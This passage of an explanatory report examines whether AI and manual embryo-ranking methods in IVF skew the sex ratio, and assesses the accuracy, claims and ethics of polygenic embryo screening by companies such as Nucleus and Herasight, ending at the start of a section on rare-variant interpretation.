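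Ueno, Berntsen and colleagues (2022), in *Correlation between an annotation-free embryo scoring system based on deep learning*, found a smaller trend at a clinic in Tokyo. Among 752 single births, the share of boys rose from 43.7% in the lowest score group to 52.2% in the highest. The trend was not statistically significant, and the team concluded that iDAScore does not correlate with the baby's sex. That conclusion is too strong, because the lowest group contained only 71 births. The interval for the difference runs from about −4 to +21 points, so the data are compatible with no effect or with one as large as in Wuhan. One author worked for Vitrolife, but the team did draw attention to the trend and recommend further tests.

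Neither study shows what happens when a clinic uses iDAScore to choose embryos, because both teams calculated the scores after the embryos had been chosen. The Wuhan clinic had thawed embryos in order of their Gardner grade, and about two-thirds of the Tokyo patients had only one frozen blastocyst to choose from. The studies also compared babies from different families, not sibling embryos.

Another difficulty is that birth records give the sex only of embryos that survived. Male and female embryos could have the same average score, but the chance of survival could rise more with the score for males. The share of boys among births would then rise with the score even though the model had not ranked male embryos higher.

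### Embryologists' grades favour male embryos too

The usual method of ranking embryos without iDAScore has a similar skew. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Sex ratio shift after frozen single blastocyst transfer*, studied births at two Chinese centres, one of them the Wuhan hospital. They matched 2,373 births so that good, fair and poor blastocysts came from similar patients. Boys made up 61.7% of the babies when the trophectoderm, the embryo's outer layer, was graded A, 56.7% when it was graded B and 49.4% when it was graded C. The grade of the inner cell mass made no significant difference.

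The last row of the table uses the published figures to compare the grade with the score. It gives the approximate chance that a boy picked at random from the births in a study came from a higher-ranked embryo than a girl picked at random from the same births, counting ties as half. If rank and sex were unrelated, the chance would be 50%.

| | Wang and colleagues | Ma and colleagues | Ueno and colleagues |
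|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking method | Trophectoderm grade | iDAScore | iDAScore |
| Single births | 2,373 | 2,968 | 752 |
| Boys in lowest group | 49.4% | 48.2% | 43.7% |
| Boys in highest group | 61.7% | 61.2% | 52.2% |
| Chance that the boy's embryo ranked higher | 54% | 54% | 52% |

On these figures, iDAScore is no more strongly linked to sex than the trophectoderm grade. The comparison is rough because some births may appear in both Chinese studies, and because the matching gave Wang and colleagues more of the best and worst embryos than a clinic would normally transfer.

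The Illingworth trial provides a better comparison because it randomly assigned patients to iDAScore or manual grading. Illingworth and colleagues report 53.5% boys in the iDAScore group and 58.6% in the control group. If these percentages refer to live births, the interval for the difference runs from about −14 to +4 points. The trial therefore gives no sign that iDAScore adds to the existing skew, and iDAScore may even reduce it. Embryos transferred in the control group were also more likely to have an A for both cell layers (68.5%, against 61.1% with iDAScore), which would tend to produce more boys if the pattern in the Chinese births holds elsewhere.

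A model's consistency could still matter. Random variation in embryologists' grades weakens any link between an embryo's grade and its sex. A widely used model ranks embryos by the same rule in every clinic, so any skew in that rule would affect all the clinics in the same direction.

### Tests on embryos of known sex

Studies of chromosome-tested embryos avoid the problem of survival because they include embryos that were never transferred. *Assessing Sex-Based Disparities in Embryo Selection Algorithms* (Popa, He and colleagues, 2023) compared three ranking methods on 1,411 such embryos. Male embryos tended to score higher under Gardner grading (p < 0.00001) and KIDScore D3, the version for day-3 embryos (p = 0.018). The differences were marginal, and the gap in Gardner grades came mostly from the trophectoderm. The deep-learning model CHLOE EQ showed no significant difference (p = 0.208).

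A later preprint on 1,334 embryos, *Embryo selection tools in IVF can favour XY embryos*, reports the same pattern and concludes that embryos can be selected without sex bias. The result for CHLOE EQ is encouraging, but the lack of a significant difference does not show that there is no difference. A model that scored embryos at random would also pass a test for sex bias, so the result is useful only alongside evidence that the model picks viable embryos.

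Small studies of births can show an excess of either sex. *Is there a relationship between morphokinetic parameters and neonatal sex* covers 187 births after selection by KIDScore and an embryologist's assessment, and 46.5% of the babies were boys. With so few births, the confidence interval runs from about 39% to 54%, which includes the usual proportion of boys.

### Why male embryos might look better

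The leading explanation for why a score can favour male embryos involves the X chromosome. Female embryos have two and silence one in each cell, which is called X inactivation. Ma and colleagues suggest that this uses energy and slows cell division, and that inactivation which begins too early may leave the embryo with fewer cells in its outer layer, the trophectoderm. A grader or model that favours fast growth or a dense outer layer would then favour male embryos without detecting their sex.

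Animal studies give this some support. Shaikh-Lesko's *X Marks the Sex-Skewed Spot* describes experiments in which faulty X inactivation accounted for much of the excess of males among IVF mice. The researchers could reverse the excess by changing the fluid the embryos grew in. In cattle, *Difference in Developmental Kinetics of Y-Specific Monoclonal Antibody Sorted Male and Female* reports that more than 55% of embryos in a mostly male group had become expanded blastocysts by day seven, compared with 25% in a mostly female group.

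The evidence on whether human embryos of one sex develop faster is mixed. *Diameter of Human Day Five Blastocysts and Birth Sex* found no link between an embryo's size on day 5 and the baby's sex, and cites a study in which male embryos took longer to become blastocysts. Wang and colleagues found almost the same share of boys from day-5 and day-6 blastocysts. Embryo quality seems to matter more. In *Effect of development speed and quality of blastocyst on singleton birthweight*, boys made up 58.8% of births from good day-5 embryos and 53.9% from good day-6 embryos, but only 49.0% and 36.0% from poorer embryos of the same ages.

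Some of the skew may arise before anyone ranks the embryos. *Changes in sex ratio from fertilization to birth in assisted-reproductive-treatment cycles* reports 125 boys per 100 girls after ordinary IVF with a blastocyst transfer, and 103 after a transfer at the four- to eight-cell stage. For ICSI, the figures were 104 and 95. Longer culture may reduce the number of female embryos that reach the blastocyst stage. The Tokyo clinic used only ICSI, which may help explain why just 50.3% of its babies were boys.

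Embryo images contain some information about sex. VerMilyea describes a deep-learning model trained on about 3,000 images of day-5 embryos to tell male from female. It was correct for about two-thirds of the embryos it rated most clearly male and about two-thirds of those it rated most clearly female. According to Scimex's *Can AI predict an embryo's sex before we can?* (2026), a model trained on more than 500 videos predicted sex with 61% accuracy once embryos had passed the eight-cell stage. The images used to train a model to predict pregnancy contain the same visual differences.

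### From a gap in scores to a gap in births

Suppose a patient has one male and one female embryo. Scores for each sex follow a bell curve with the same standard deviation, and the male average is *d* standard deviations higher. If the two scores are independent, their variances add, so the male score minus the female score has an average of *d* and a standard deviation of √2. The male embryo therefore scores higher with probability Φ(*d*/√2), where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve below *x*.

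When *d* is 0.2, the probability is Φ(0.141), or 55.6%. The two curves overlap so much that the score would be almost useless for guessing the sex of any one embryo. Popa and colleagues likewise consider the gaps they found too small for reliable sex selection. But a gap this small can still change the sex ratio over thousands of choices.

For real cohorts, the standard deviation should be the one among siblings, because factors that raise or lower all of a patient's scores together cancel out when the clinic compares her embryos. If these shared factors account for half of the variance in scores, a gap of 0.2 standard deviations across all embryos becomes 0.28 within a cohort, and the male embryo ranks first 57.9% of the time.

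The effect across all patients is smaller because many have embryos of only one sex. With two embryos, about a quarter of patients have two males, a quarter have two females and half have one of each. If *d* is 0.2 within the cohort, the first-ranked embryo is male for 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.556, or 52.8%, of patients. With five embryos, it is male for about 55.8%. The share grows with the number of embryos because the best embryo in a large cohort usually scores near the top of the scale, where males are more common.

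Later transfers make the skew among births smaller than the skew among first choices, unless patients stop after one attempt. Take the patient with one embryo of each sex again, and suppose that each embryo has a 50% chance of producing a baby and that she stops after one birth. The male embryo is transferred first 55.6% of the time, but the other embryo is transferred if the first transfer fails, so 51.9% of babies born to such patients are boys.

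The effect on a whole country's sex ratio would be modest. The Persistent's *IVF might be making more boys* puts the share of babies conceived through IVF at about 2% in the United States, 9% in Denmark and 12% in Spain. If IVF accounts for 10% of births and selection raises the share of boys among them by five percentage points, the national share rises by half a percentage point, from 105 boys per 100 girls to about 107. Replacing manual grading with a model would change the ratio only to the extent that the model favours boys more or less than manual grading does.

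### Other traits

A score can select for a trait only if sibling embryos differ in it. This usually rules out parental age, because it is the same for all embryos from one egg collection. Age could matter if a patient had frozen embryos from two collections several years apart.

Siblings also have mostly the same ancestry, though the proportions can differ somewhat when a parent has mixed ancestry. Afnan, Rudin and colleagues, in *Ethical Implementation of Artificial Intelligence to Select Embryos in In Vitro Fertilization*, warn that an algorithm biased towards a certain race could have large social consequences, but they report no measurements of such a bias. The more likely harm is unequal treatment of patients. If a model gave lower scores to embryos from one population and a clinic discarded every embryo below a cut-off, patients from that population would lose more embryos.

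Genetic variants that affect early growth are a more plausible target. If a parent has one copy of a variant, about half of the embryos inherit it. Embryos with a variant that speeds up cell division or thickens the outer layer would tend to score higher, and the same formula would apply. A common variant probably has a much weaker effect than a whole sex chromosome. At a *d* of 0.02, for example, the embryo with the variant would rank first 50.6% of the time. A rare variant might have a larger effect. The studies of iDAScore and sex did not compare the scores with individual variants, so these effects remain hypothetical.

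For chromosome number, by contrast, Cimadomo and colleagues measured a link with the score. Few people would call this link unintended, because a model meant to predict pregnancy should rank aneuploid embryos lower.

The evidence on later health is thin. Ueno and colleagues found birth defects in 4.0% of babies from the highest score group and 5.6% from the lowest. The difference was not significant, and the lowest group included only four affected babies. They did not follow the children as they grew up. A score could affect later health if variants that help an embryo grow also change the risk of disease in adulthood, but nobody knows whether this happens or in which direction.

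### Testing and adjusting a score

Ueno and colleagues propose testing models on embryos whose sex is known from a chromosome test, and counting how often a male embryo ranks above a female one in the same cycle. In a cohort of two males and three females, a score unrelated to sex would put a male first 40% of the time. Researchers can add up these chances across all cohorts to get a baseline, then compare it with the number of times a male embryo actually came first. Cimadomo and colleagues used a similar within-cohort design to study euploidy, and researchers could use the same kind of data to test whether a score favours one sex.

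The test takes few resources for anyone who has the scores and chromosome results, far fewer than waiting for enough births to reveal a skew. Its main weakness is that patients who choose chromosome testing may differ from those who do not. It also covers only traits that someone has recorded. A similar test for growth variants would require much more detailed DNA data from many embryos.

If a test finds a skew, software can correct the scores. Suppose male embryos average 0.2 points higher than their sisters. Subtracting 0.2 from every male score would turn a male embryo's 8.5 into 8.3, and a sister with 8.4 would then rank first. But this correction requires data on each embryo's sex, and determining sex reliably takes a biopsy, which costs money and carries some risk. VerMilyea suggests that a model that predicts sex from images might help correct the male bias, but his own model is wrong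 about 25 to 30% of the time even at its most extreme scores.

Recording the sex also makes deliberate selection easier. VerMilyea raises the possibility of using his model in countries that prohibit genetic testing for sex selection. British law bans sex selection for social reasons, so a British clinic would have to keep the embryo's sex out of the choice. Software could apply the correction without displaying the sex, though staff might infer it from the change in the score.

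A developer could avoid these problems by using the embryos' sex only during training. Training would penalise the model for scoring male embryos higher, and the finished model would need only the images. The loss of accuracy would probably be small, because when *d* is 0.2, the average gap between the sexes accounts for only about 1% of the variation in scores. But the penalty might also suppress useful information about the outer layer. Even if the averages were equal, males could still be more common among the highest scores, so the developer would have to repeat the test on cohorts.

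Separate scoring rules for male and female embryos might in theory be more accurate. In *Inner Cell Mass Grade and Earlier Blastulation Are Associated with Pregnancy Outcomes*, the only visible feature significantly associated with live birth was the day of freezing among male euploid embryos and the grade of the inner cell mass among female ones. This is weak evidence for separate rules, because a feature can by chance be significant in one group and not in the other. Separate rules would also require the clinic to know each embryo's sex.

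A simpler option is to choose at random between embryos with nearly equal scores. This weakens any unintended selection, even for traits that nobody has thought to test, without the clinic having to know which embryos have them. It barely lowers the chance of pregnancy if small differences in score are weak predictors of it. It doesn't address selection between embryos whose scores differ more, and some patients may dislike leaving the choice of which embryo to transfer first to chance.

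Changing the culture fluid, as in the mouse experiments, might remove part of the skew at its source. It could also help if too few female embryos reach the blastocyst stage, a problem that adjusting the ranking can't fix. But a new fluid could affect pregnancy rates or the children's health, so clinics would need human trials before adopting one for this purpose.

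## Polygenic scores: predicting disease and traits from an embryo's DNA

A polygenic score estimates a future person's disease risk, height or intelligence from an embryo's DNA. Parents can use these scores to choose among embryos and so shift heritable traits deliberately, whereas the image models covered so far can shift them by accident. American companies have sold such tests since 2019, according to Hokkaido University's *A new global review shows countries taking very different approaches to regulating*, though British law does not permit them.

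Porneso (2026), in *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do*, names four providers: Genomic Prediction, Orchid, Nucleus Genomics and Herasight. Nucleus and Herasight predict IQ as well as disease. Komando (2026), in *A Peter Thiel-backed startup says its AI can find a 14-point IQ*, reports that Nucleus charges about $6,000 on top of IVF for up to 20 embryos. CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents* (2026) reports that the company says it can screen for conditions including about 2,000 hereditary diseases. Many hereditary diseases come from a single gene, and screening for them needs a different kind of evidence from polygenic scores.

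### From a biopsy to a genome

A biopsy yields only a few cells, and a routine chromosome test reads scattered fragments of their DNA. These fragments are enough to count chromosomes, but they miss most of the variants in a polygenic score. *An Open-Source Repo for Embryo Selection, Validated on OpenSNP*, which describes free software for the whole process, calls filling in the missing variants a subtle step.

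The parents' DNA makes this much easier. A laboratory can read it thoroughly from blood or saliva. Because paired chromosomes exchange segments, each chromosome a child inherits from a parent is made up of a few long blocks from that parent's two copies. The laboratory only has to work out which copy each block came from. For example, the embryo's fragments might match the mother's first copy of chromosome 7 along the first third of its length and her second copy after that. The laboratory can then use the mother's sequence to fill in the gaps between the fragments.

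This reconstruction uses ordinary probability calculations and does not need a neural network. It cannot reveal a mutation that neither parent carries, and an error about where a block ends puts the wrong variants near the boundary. Such errors have little effect on a score that adds up very many small effects, but they can matter a great deal in a test for one harmful variant.

### From a genome to a score

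The weights in a polygenic score come from genome-wide association studies. Researchers collect DNA from hundreds of thousands of people and use ordinary regression to estimate, one variant at a time, how much a trait changes on average with each extra copy of the variant. The effects are tiny. For a variant that increases height, Porneso gives 0.1 to 1 millimetre per copy.

Everyone has zero, one or two copies of each variant. The software multiplies the number of copies of each variant by its weight and adds up the results. If three variants have weights of 0.8, 0.5 and −0.3 millimetres, an embryo with two, one and zero copies scores 2.1 millimetres, and a sibling with one, one and two copies scores 0.7. Real scores work the same way but may include millions of variants.

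Machine learning is mainly used to turn the association study's results into the final weights. Neighbouring variants are usually inherited together, so one variant that affects height makes its neighbours appear to affect it too, and adding all their raw weights would count the same effect many times. Software therefore estimates the weights jointly, shrinks most of them towards zero, and tunes the amount of shrinkage on people whose data it has not yet used. Statisticians would call much of this penalised or Bayesian regression.

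Companies tend to call polygenic scoring AI. Nucleus Genomics' press release *Genomics Goes Public* presents the nine disease models in its Origin family as "open-weight AI models". The company's preprint *Within- and Between-Family Validation of Nine Polygenic Risk Scores* describes nine disease scores built by pooling association studies of about 1.5 million people. A score like this is a long sum, so anyone with the weights can see what each variant contributed, which is not possible with a deep network such as iDAScore. But the biology behind a variant's contribution is often unknown. Porneso notes that almost all the variants lie in stretches of DNA with no known function.

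The last step, also ordinary statistics, converts the sum into a result parents can understand. For height or IQ, the company compares the embryo's score with the scores of a reference population and converts the difference into centimetres or points. For a disease, it combines the score with the average risk in the population to estimate a lifetime risk.

### How accurate the scores are

Researchers usually report a polygenic score's accuracy as R², the share of the differences between people in a trait that the score accounts for. *Variable prediction accuracy of polygenic scores within an ancestry group* cites 24.4% for height and up to 13% for years of education. Most traits are much harder to predict. In *Genomic prediction of IQ is modern snake oil*, the geneticist Sasha Gusev cites an analysis of 813 traits in about 269,000 British people, in which polygenic scores averaged an R² of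 1.6%, compared with 7.5% for a model using only age, sex and fine-scale ancestry.

Porneso gives a higher average, 10%, and the two figures probably cover different sets of traits. Even at 10%, a person's traits can differ widely from what the scores predict. Porneso points out that people with top scores for height are often of average height, and some with low scores are tall.

### The gain from choosing among siblings

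An R² can be used to calculate how much a couple can expect to gain by choosing the highest-scoring embryo over a random one. Three numbers determine this expected gain.

The first is the standard deviation of the trait, σ, which is 15 points for IQ. The second is how much the scores of siblings differ. Across the population, the part of the trait that the score predicts has a standard deviation of σ × √R². About half of that variance lies between families and half between siblings, so the standard deviation among siblings is σ × √(R²/2). The third number, *e*(*n*), is how far the highest of *n* random draws from a bell curve lies above the average, in standard deviations. The formula is:

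gain = σ × √(R²/2) × *e*(*n*)

With an R² of 0.10 and five embryos, the gain is 15 × 0.224 × 1.163, or about 3.9 IQ points. The table shows the gain for other cohorts, in IQ points.

| Embryos | *e*(*n*) | Gain if R² is 0.10 | Gain if R² is 0.19 | Highest minus lowest if R² is 0.19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.9 | 2.6 | 5.2 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 3.9 | 5.4 | 10.8 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 5.2 | 7.1 | 14.2 |
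| 20 | 1.87 | 6.3 | 8.6 | 17.3 |

Choosing between two embryos by polygenic score gives about half the gain of choosing among five. Porneso therefore goes too far in arguing that ranking does not work with fewer than five embryos because siblings are too similar. Each additional embryo adds less, and going from ten to twenty increases the gain by only about a fifth.

In *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, Gusev simulated 100,000 families and found that selecting among ten embryos would add at most about 6 IQ points, which corresponds to an R² of about 0.14. He compares this with the scores of people who take two IQ tests 30 days apart, which differ by 8 points on average. That difference does not cancel the gain, because test error raises a score as often as it lowers it, while selection would raise the average.

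The formula also assumes that the chosen embryo becomes a child. If each transfer has a 50% chance of producing a baby and a couple transfers five embryos in ranked order until one succeeds, the expected gain among the babies born falls from 3.9 points to about 2.2. *Embryo selection*, an older analysis by the writer Gwern Branwen, found that choosing among ten embryos with the best score available in 2016 gained about 3 points in theory. After he modelled the eggs, embryos and pregnancies that patients lose along the way, the gain was 0.39 points in one patient population and 0.68 in another. Scores have improved a lot since then, but these losses still reduce the gain.

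### The 14-point claim

In September 2026 Nucleus presented a new set of models, Vitruvian. InfoVaticana's *Nucleus, la empresa de embriones respaldada por el fondo de Thiel* (2026), an article on a Spanish Catholic news site, reports that the company's founder, Kian Sadeghi, said the intelligence model could "optimise" an embryo's DNA by up to 14 IQ points. The article's headline presents this as a child with 14 more IQ points.

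The figure comes from a technical document that Nucleus published that month. According to Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ*, the document puts the expected gap between the highest- and lowest-scored embryos at 14.3 points among ten embryos and 10.8 among five. A couple with ten embryos would gain 14.3 points only if they would otherwise have chosen the lowest-scored one. By the company's method, the highest-scored embryo has an expected advantage of about 7.2 points over an average one.

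These numbers fit the formula. Among ten embryos, the lowest score is on average as far below the mean as the highest is above it, so the gap between them is twice the gain over an average embryo. A gap of 14.3 points implies an R² of about 0.19, and Radar Digital reports that the model explained about 19% of the variation in cognitive ability in the company's evaluation. The same R² gives a gap of 10.8 points for five embryos. Komando cites an outside analysis that put the advantage over an average embryo closer to 5 points. The formula gives roughly that advantage for five embryos at Nucleus's accuracy, so the two estimates may differ only in the number of embryos.

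All of these figures are calculations. Nucleus tested its predictions on about 40,000 siblings of European ancestry in UK Biobank, a large research database, but did not measure the IQ of children born after this kind of selection.

According to InfoVaticana, the computational biologist Lior Pachter objects that the 10.8-point figure assumes people choose partners at random with respect to the trait, which he says is false for cognitive traits. When partners resemble each other, more of the genetic variation lies between families and less between siblings. If partners' scores have a correlation of 0.2, the variance among siblings is a fifth smaller than the formula assumes. That would weaken the claim but not overturn it, since the gap among five embryos would fall from 10.8 points to about 9.7, and the gap among ten from 14.3 to about 12.8.

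A more serious problem is that an average gain is a poor guide to an individual choice. If the score has an R² of 0.19 and siblings' IQs have a correlation of 0.5, the sibling with the higher score will have the higher IQ about 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

The National Advertising Division, the American advertising industry's self-regulatory body, objected on similar grounds and recommended on 11 September 2026 that Nucleus change or drop some of its claims. According to Radar Digital, it found that the evidence did not show that Nucleus could accurately identify which embryo would have the highest IQ as an adult. The Biotech Times' *NAD recommends Nucleus Genomics modify embryo screening ad claims* (2026) reports that the ruling also covered claims about disease risk, height and eye colour. Nucleus disagreed and said it would appeal.

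### What a halved risk means

Companies often advertise a *relative* reduction in disease risk, the percentage by which the risk falls. The *absolute* reduction is the risk without selection minus the risk with it, and it determines how many cases selection prevents.

In a common statistical model, everyone has a liability to a disease, made up of genes, environment and luck, and becomes ill if it exceeds a threshold. Liabilities follow a bell curve, so if 10% of people get the disease, the threshold is 1.28 standard deviations above the average. Choosing the lowest-risk embryo of five using a polygenic score with an R² of 0.10 lowers expected liability by 0.26 standard deviations. About 5.9% of children chosen this way would still get the disease. The next table applies the same calculation to a rarer disease and a more common one.

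| Risk with a random embryo | Risk with the lowest-scored of five | Relative reduction | Absolute reduction | Births per case prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.44% | 56% | 0.56 points | about 180 |
| 10% | 5.9% | 41% | 4.1 points | about 24 |
| 30% | 21.3% | 29% | 8.7 points | about 12 |

The relative reduction is largest for the rarest disease, where selection prevents the fewest cases. A couple who read only the percentages in the third column would rank the benefits in reverse order.

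Nucleus promises in a press release a reduction of more than 50% in common diseases, such as Alzheimer's, diabetes and cancers, with five embryos. In this model, an R² of 0.10 gives a 50% reduction only if the lifetime risk is about 3% or less. For a disease with a risk of 10%, the score would need an R² of about 0.16. A few scores may be that good. *Development and validation of polygenic scores for within-family prediction of disease risks*, a Herasight preprint on seventeen diseases, reports an R² of up to 0.21 on the liability scale, for type 2 diabetes. But even that score would reduce a 30% risk by only about 41%. The promise is plausible for some diseases and scores but too generous in general.

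Porneso puts the possible reduction for type 2 diabetes at up to 15%. A 15% reduction would lower a 30% risk to 25.5% if it is relative, or to 15% if it is in percentage points. Parents who see such a figure should ask for the risk before and after selection.

### Accuracy within families

A score can predict well across the population and still be much less useful for choosing between siblings. Parents provide both genes and a home. If variants associated with education are more common in families with more books and money, an association study will attribute some of the home's effect to the variants. Including that effect in the score helps predict how strangers will differ, but it doesn't help rank embryos that will grow up in the same home.

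King's College London's *What do polygenic scores really predict* argues that it is reasonable for most purposes to combine information from within and between families, but names embryo selection as the case where accuracy within families matters. Sibling studies find smaller genetic effects than population studies for height, educational attainment and cognitive ability. The reduction is especially large for education, where only about half of the score's association remains after researchers account for the parents' genes. Halving the association halves the gain from selection, which is equivalent to dividing R² by four in the formula. A score with an R² of 0.13 across the population would therefore perform like one with an R² of about 0.03.

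For IQ, the providers' more recent evidence is stronger. Herasight's *Interpreting Polygenic Prediction of Cognitive Ability* (2026) tested a new score on two groups of siblings, including 4,642 pairs from UK Biobank, and found an association of about 0.45 within families. Squaring this gives an R² of about 0.20, very close to Nucleus's figure. The association is with *latent* ability, an estimate of what people would score on a test without measurement error, so it would be lower for ordinary test results. The study still makes it hard to argue that polygenic scores for IQ reflect only family background.

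Disease scores have had less scrutiny of this kind. According to Herasight's preprint, researchers have tested very few of them within families, although the company tested its own this way.

### Ancestry and changing environments

Most association studies used people of European ancestry. The variants in a score are often markers that sit near the variant that causes an effect and are usually inherited with it. These pairings differ between populations, so a good marker in one population can be a poor one in another. Porneso notes that predictions for people of African, Asian or mixed ancestry are noisier even when researchers correct for genetic background.

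In *Interpreting Polygenic Prediction of Cognitive Ability*, Herasight's score kept about 66% of its effect among African Americans. If the gain shrinks in proportion, an African American couple could expect about 4.6 points where a couple of European ancestry could expect 7 for the same price. In *Technical and ethical challenges in polygenic embryo selection*, a paper from the BioBank Japan project, Namba, Akiyama and colleagues call the efficacy of selection questionable because of current technical problems.

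Ancestry can also distort the risk a company reports. Average scores differ between populations for reasons that may be unrelated to disease, so a company might rank sibling embryos correctly but put all of them in the wrong risk category.

Accuracy also varies within a single ancestry group. *Variable prediction accuracy of polygenic scores within an ancestry group* found that it depended on people's age, sex and socioeconomic status. Accuracy may also change over time, because the adults in today's databases grew up decades ago. *Want a tall, smart child?*, an article from the University of Melbourne, warns that variants which contributed to diabetes in the 1960s may act differently today. Porneso gives the extreme example of weights derived from the schooling of sixteenth-century women, which would predict nothing about education now. A person selected as an embryo in 2026 might develop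 heart disease in the 2080s, and nobody can test a score in that future environment.

### When providers disagree

Herasight's *Building Better Scores For Embryo Screening* argues that companies differ dramatically in how well their predictors work, both overall and across ancestries, and in how thoroughly they test them. Herasight sells a competing product, but its claim is easy to believe because companies can use different association studies, methods of shrinking the weights and baseline risks.

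The essay *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection*, by the blogger Scott Alexander, describes an open dispute between two companies. When Herasight launched an IQ predictor that it said was worth six to nine points, it accused Nucleus of misleading and unreliable predictions. The two companies now report similar accuracy for IQ, but they could still recommend different embryos, just as two image models with the same AUC can rank the same embryos differently. If two scores have a correlation of 0.6 among siblings, they put a pair of embryos in opposite orders about 30% of the time. A couple who bought both reports would then have no good way to tell which ranking to trust.

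An opinion article in Live Science (2026) points out that there is no agreed standard for how accurate a polygenic score must be before a company may use it to select embryos, and that companies have little obligation to disclose which studies their services rely on.

### Traits that move together

Many variants affect more than one trait (pleiotropy), so selecting for one trait can shift another. *Want a tall, smart child?* raises this concern about selecting for education. Variants associated with more schooling also tend to be associated with a higher risk of bipolar disorder.

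The size of the side effect depends on how strongly the two scores correlate among siblings. If the correlation is 0.2, selecting on the first score shifts the second by a fifth as much as selecting on the second directly would. In the disease model above, with five embryos and an R² of 0.10 for the disease score, that shift would raise a 1% risk to about 1.15%. The harm is small for one family, but it would add up if many couples selected for the same trait. *Interpreting Polygenic Prediction of Cognitive Ability* found no substantial adverse side effects of this kind for its IQ score among the conditions it examined.

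Parents can also look at the other scores before deciding. In a discussion of *The practical guide to superbabies*, a guide written by supporters, one reader suggests first removing any embryo that is worse than another embryo on every trait the couple cares about. This works well for two unrelated traits, leaving an average of 2.3 embryos out of five. With five unrelated traits, an average of more than four would remain, and the couple would have to weigh the traits against each other.

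Selecting for several traits at once also reduces the gain in each. If a couple gives equal weight to four unrelated traits with equally accurate scores, each trait improves half as much as it would if they selected for it alone. A couple therefore can't add together the advertised gains for IQ, heart disease and diabetes.

### The case for selection

The supporters' best argument is that a patient with several embryos has to choose one anyway, so if two look equally likely to produce a baby, a score that is right 60% of the time is better than a coin toss, and using it doesn't change anyone's DNA. Alexander's essay calls polygenic screening a natural extension of two well-validated technologies, one of which is the genetic testing that clinics already do on embryos.

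Supporters also see embryo screening as preventive medicine. Sadeghi told Axios that genomics is "one of the greatest preventative medicine tools that's ever existed" (*Startup to use AI to assess disease risk in embryos*, 2025). The argument is most persuasive for couples with a strong family history of a serious disease. Their children start from a higher risk, so selecting embryos with the same score can prevent more cases per birth.

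Herasight argues that its tests within families show that its predictors work for the purpose it sells them for. This answers the older criticism that scores mainly detect family background. Supporters can add that a conventional trial would have to follow children for sixty years to count their heart attacks, and the score would be obsolete long before it ended. Comparing adult siblings is a reasonable substitute because it shows whether the score predicts which of two people with the same parents became ill.

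In the interview *How Much Can Embryo Selection Increase IQ?*, Jonathan Anomaly of Herasight says that most parents weigh intelligence against health rather than simply choosing the embryo with the highest predicted IQ. If he is right, critics who assume couples select only for IQ have misjudged the customers. However, his company sells the test, and early customers may not resemble later ones.

### The professional societies' objections

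The main professional bodies oppose clinical use of polygenic embryo screening for now. In a December 2025 statement quoted by Porneso, ASRM found too little evidence that the screening predicts accurately, is safe or has clinical value. Radar Digital reports that ASRM also considers selection for non-medical traits, such as intelligence and height, outside the scope of reproductive medicine.

The International Society of Psychiatric Genetics classes polygenic scores as research analyses and does not recommend them for clinical use. According to InfoVaticana, the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics has warned that polygenic embryo selection is advancing too fast on too little evidence.

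The sibling studies weaken ASRM's objection on accuracy, at least for some scores and for people of European ancestry. They do much less to answer its objections on safety and clinical value. A study of adult siblings cannot show whether patients who use the scores have fewer babies or go through more treatment, and both are possible. In the cohort described in the first section, embryo A had a 50% chance of producing a baby and the average embryo had 30%. If a couple ranked those embryos on a score unrelated to viability, the first embryo they chose would have, on average, a 30% chance.

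They could limit this loss by using the score only to choose between embryos of similar quality. But if only two of the five are similar, the expected gain at an R² of 0.10 falls from 3.9 IQ points to 1.9. Porneso concludes that selection is poorly suited to infertile couples and better suited to people who can produce ten or more viable embryos. Some couples might also undergo extra egg collections to have more embryos to choose from, which would add physical burden and expense.

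Porneso is more optimistic about disease scores in medicine generally. Scientists are evaluating a score for cardiovascular disease so that high scorers can be treated early, and have called for studies that follow these people through life. Adults who change their diet or take a drug because of their score can stop if it turns out to be wrong, but a couple who chose an embryo on the same score could not reverse the decision.

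### The dispute over choosing traits

Even a perfectly accurate score would not settle the ethical dispute. *Precautions for polygenic embryo selection* (Ishii, 2026) reviews the choice between prohibition and cautious use. Hokkaido University's summary of the review describes concerns that parents may expect too much of a child, that people may stigmatise certain traits, that families may come to see children as products, and that the technology could revive ideas associated with eugenics.

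InfoVaticana quotes Sadeghi as saying that the service is not eugenic "at all" because it gives people information. This is a good reply to comparisons with the compulsory programmes of the twentieth century, in which governments decided who could have children. It is a weaker reply to concerns about the combined effect of many free choices, since parents who dislike the test may still buy it if other parents do. Fechtel (2026), in *Is Your Embryo Harvard Material?*, argues that screening companies pressure parents to help their children compete from the first moments of life.

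This concern applies more to some traits than to others. A child who avoids diabetes is better off even if every other child avoids it too, but much of the benefit of being tall disappears if everyone else becomes taller. Intelligence falls in between, since it helps people compete for university places but also helps them solve problems that matter to everyone. The distinction supports treating disease and height differently but does not provide a clear line for traits like intelligence. ASRM's appeal to the scope of reproductive medicine does more to settle what doctors should offer than what parents may want.

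Some critics object to the marketing. Scientific American's *The Myth of the Designer Baby* calls Nucleus's language of "genetic optimization" tone-deaf and urges parents to be wary. A company could meet this objection by advertising the gain over an average embryo along with its uncertainty. The Catholic objection is to discarding embryos, so neither this change in advertising nor a more accurate score would answer it. InfoVaticana cites the Vatican's 2008 instruction *Dignitas personae*, which condemns testing embryos in order to eliminate some because of their characteristics.

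Public opinion is more favourable than professional opinion. Hokkaido University reports that many Americans support using polygenic scores to reduce disease risk and that some are open to using them for other traits. Ishii recommends precautionary rules and better public understanding of what the scores can reliably predict.

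## AI in the interpretation of rare genetic variants

A polygenic score adds up the tiny effects of many common variants, but a rare variant in a single gene can cause a serious disease by itself. Misjudging one such variant can therefore lead a clinic to exclude a healthy embryo or select an affected one. *Missense* variants, which replace one amino acid in a protein with another, are often the hardest to judge because some ruin the protein while many have no effect. Chen, Fayer and colleagues (2026), in *Gene- and domain-aware calibration increases the clinical utility of variant effect predictors*, report that about 90% of the missense variants in ClinVar, a public database where laboratories share their classifications, are variants of uncertain significance. Machine-learning models can score almost any missense variant, even one that no laboratory has seen before.

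### Five classes and a points system

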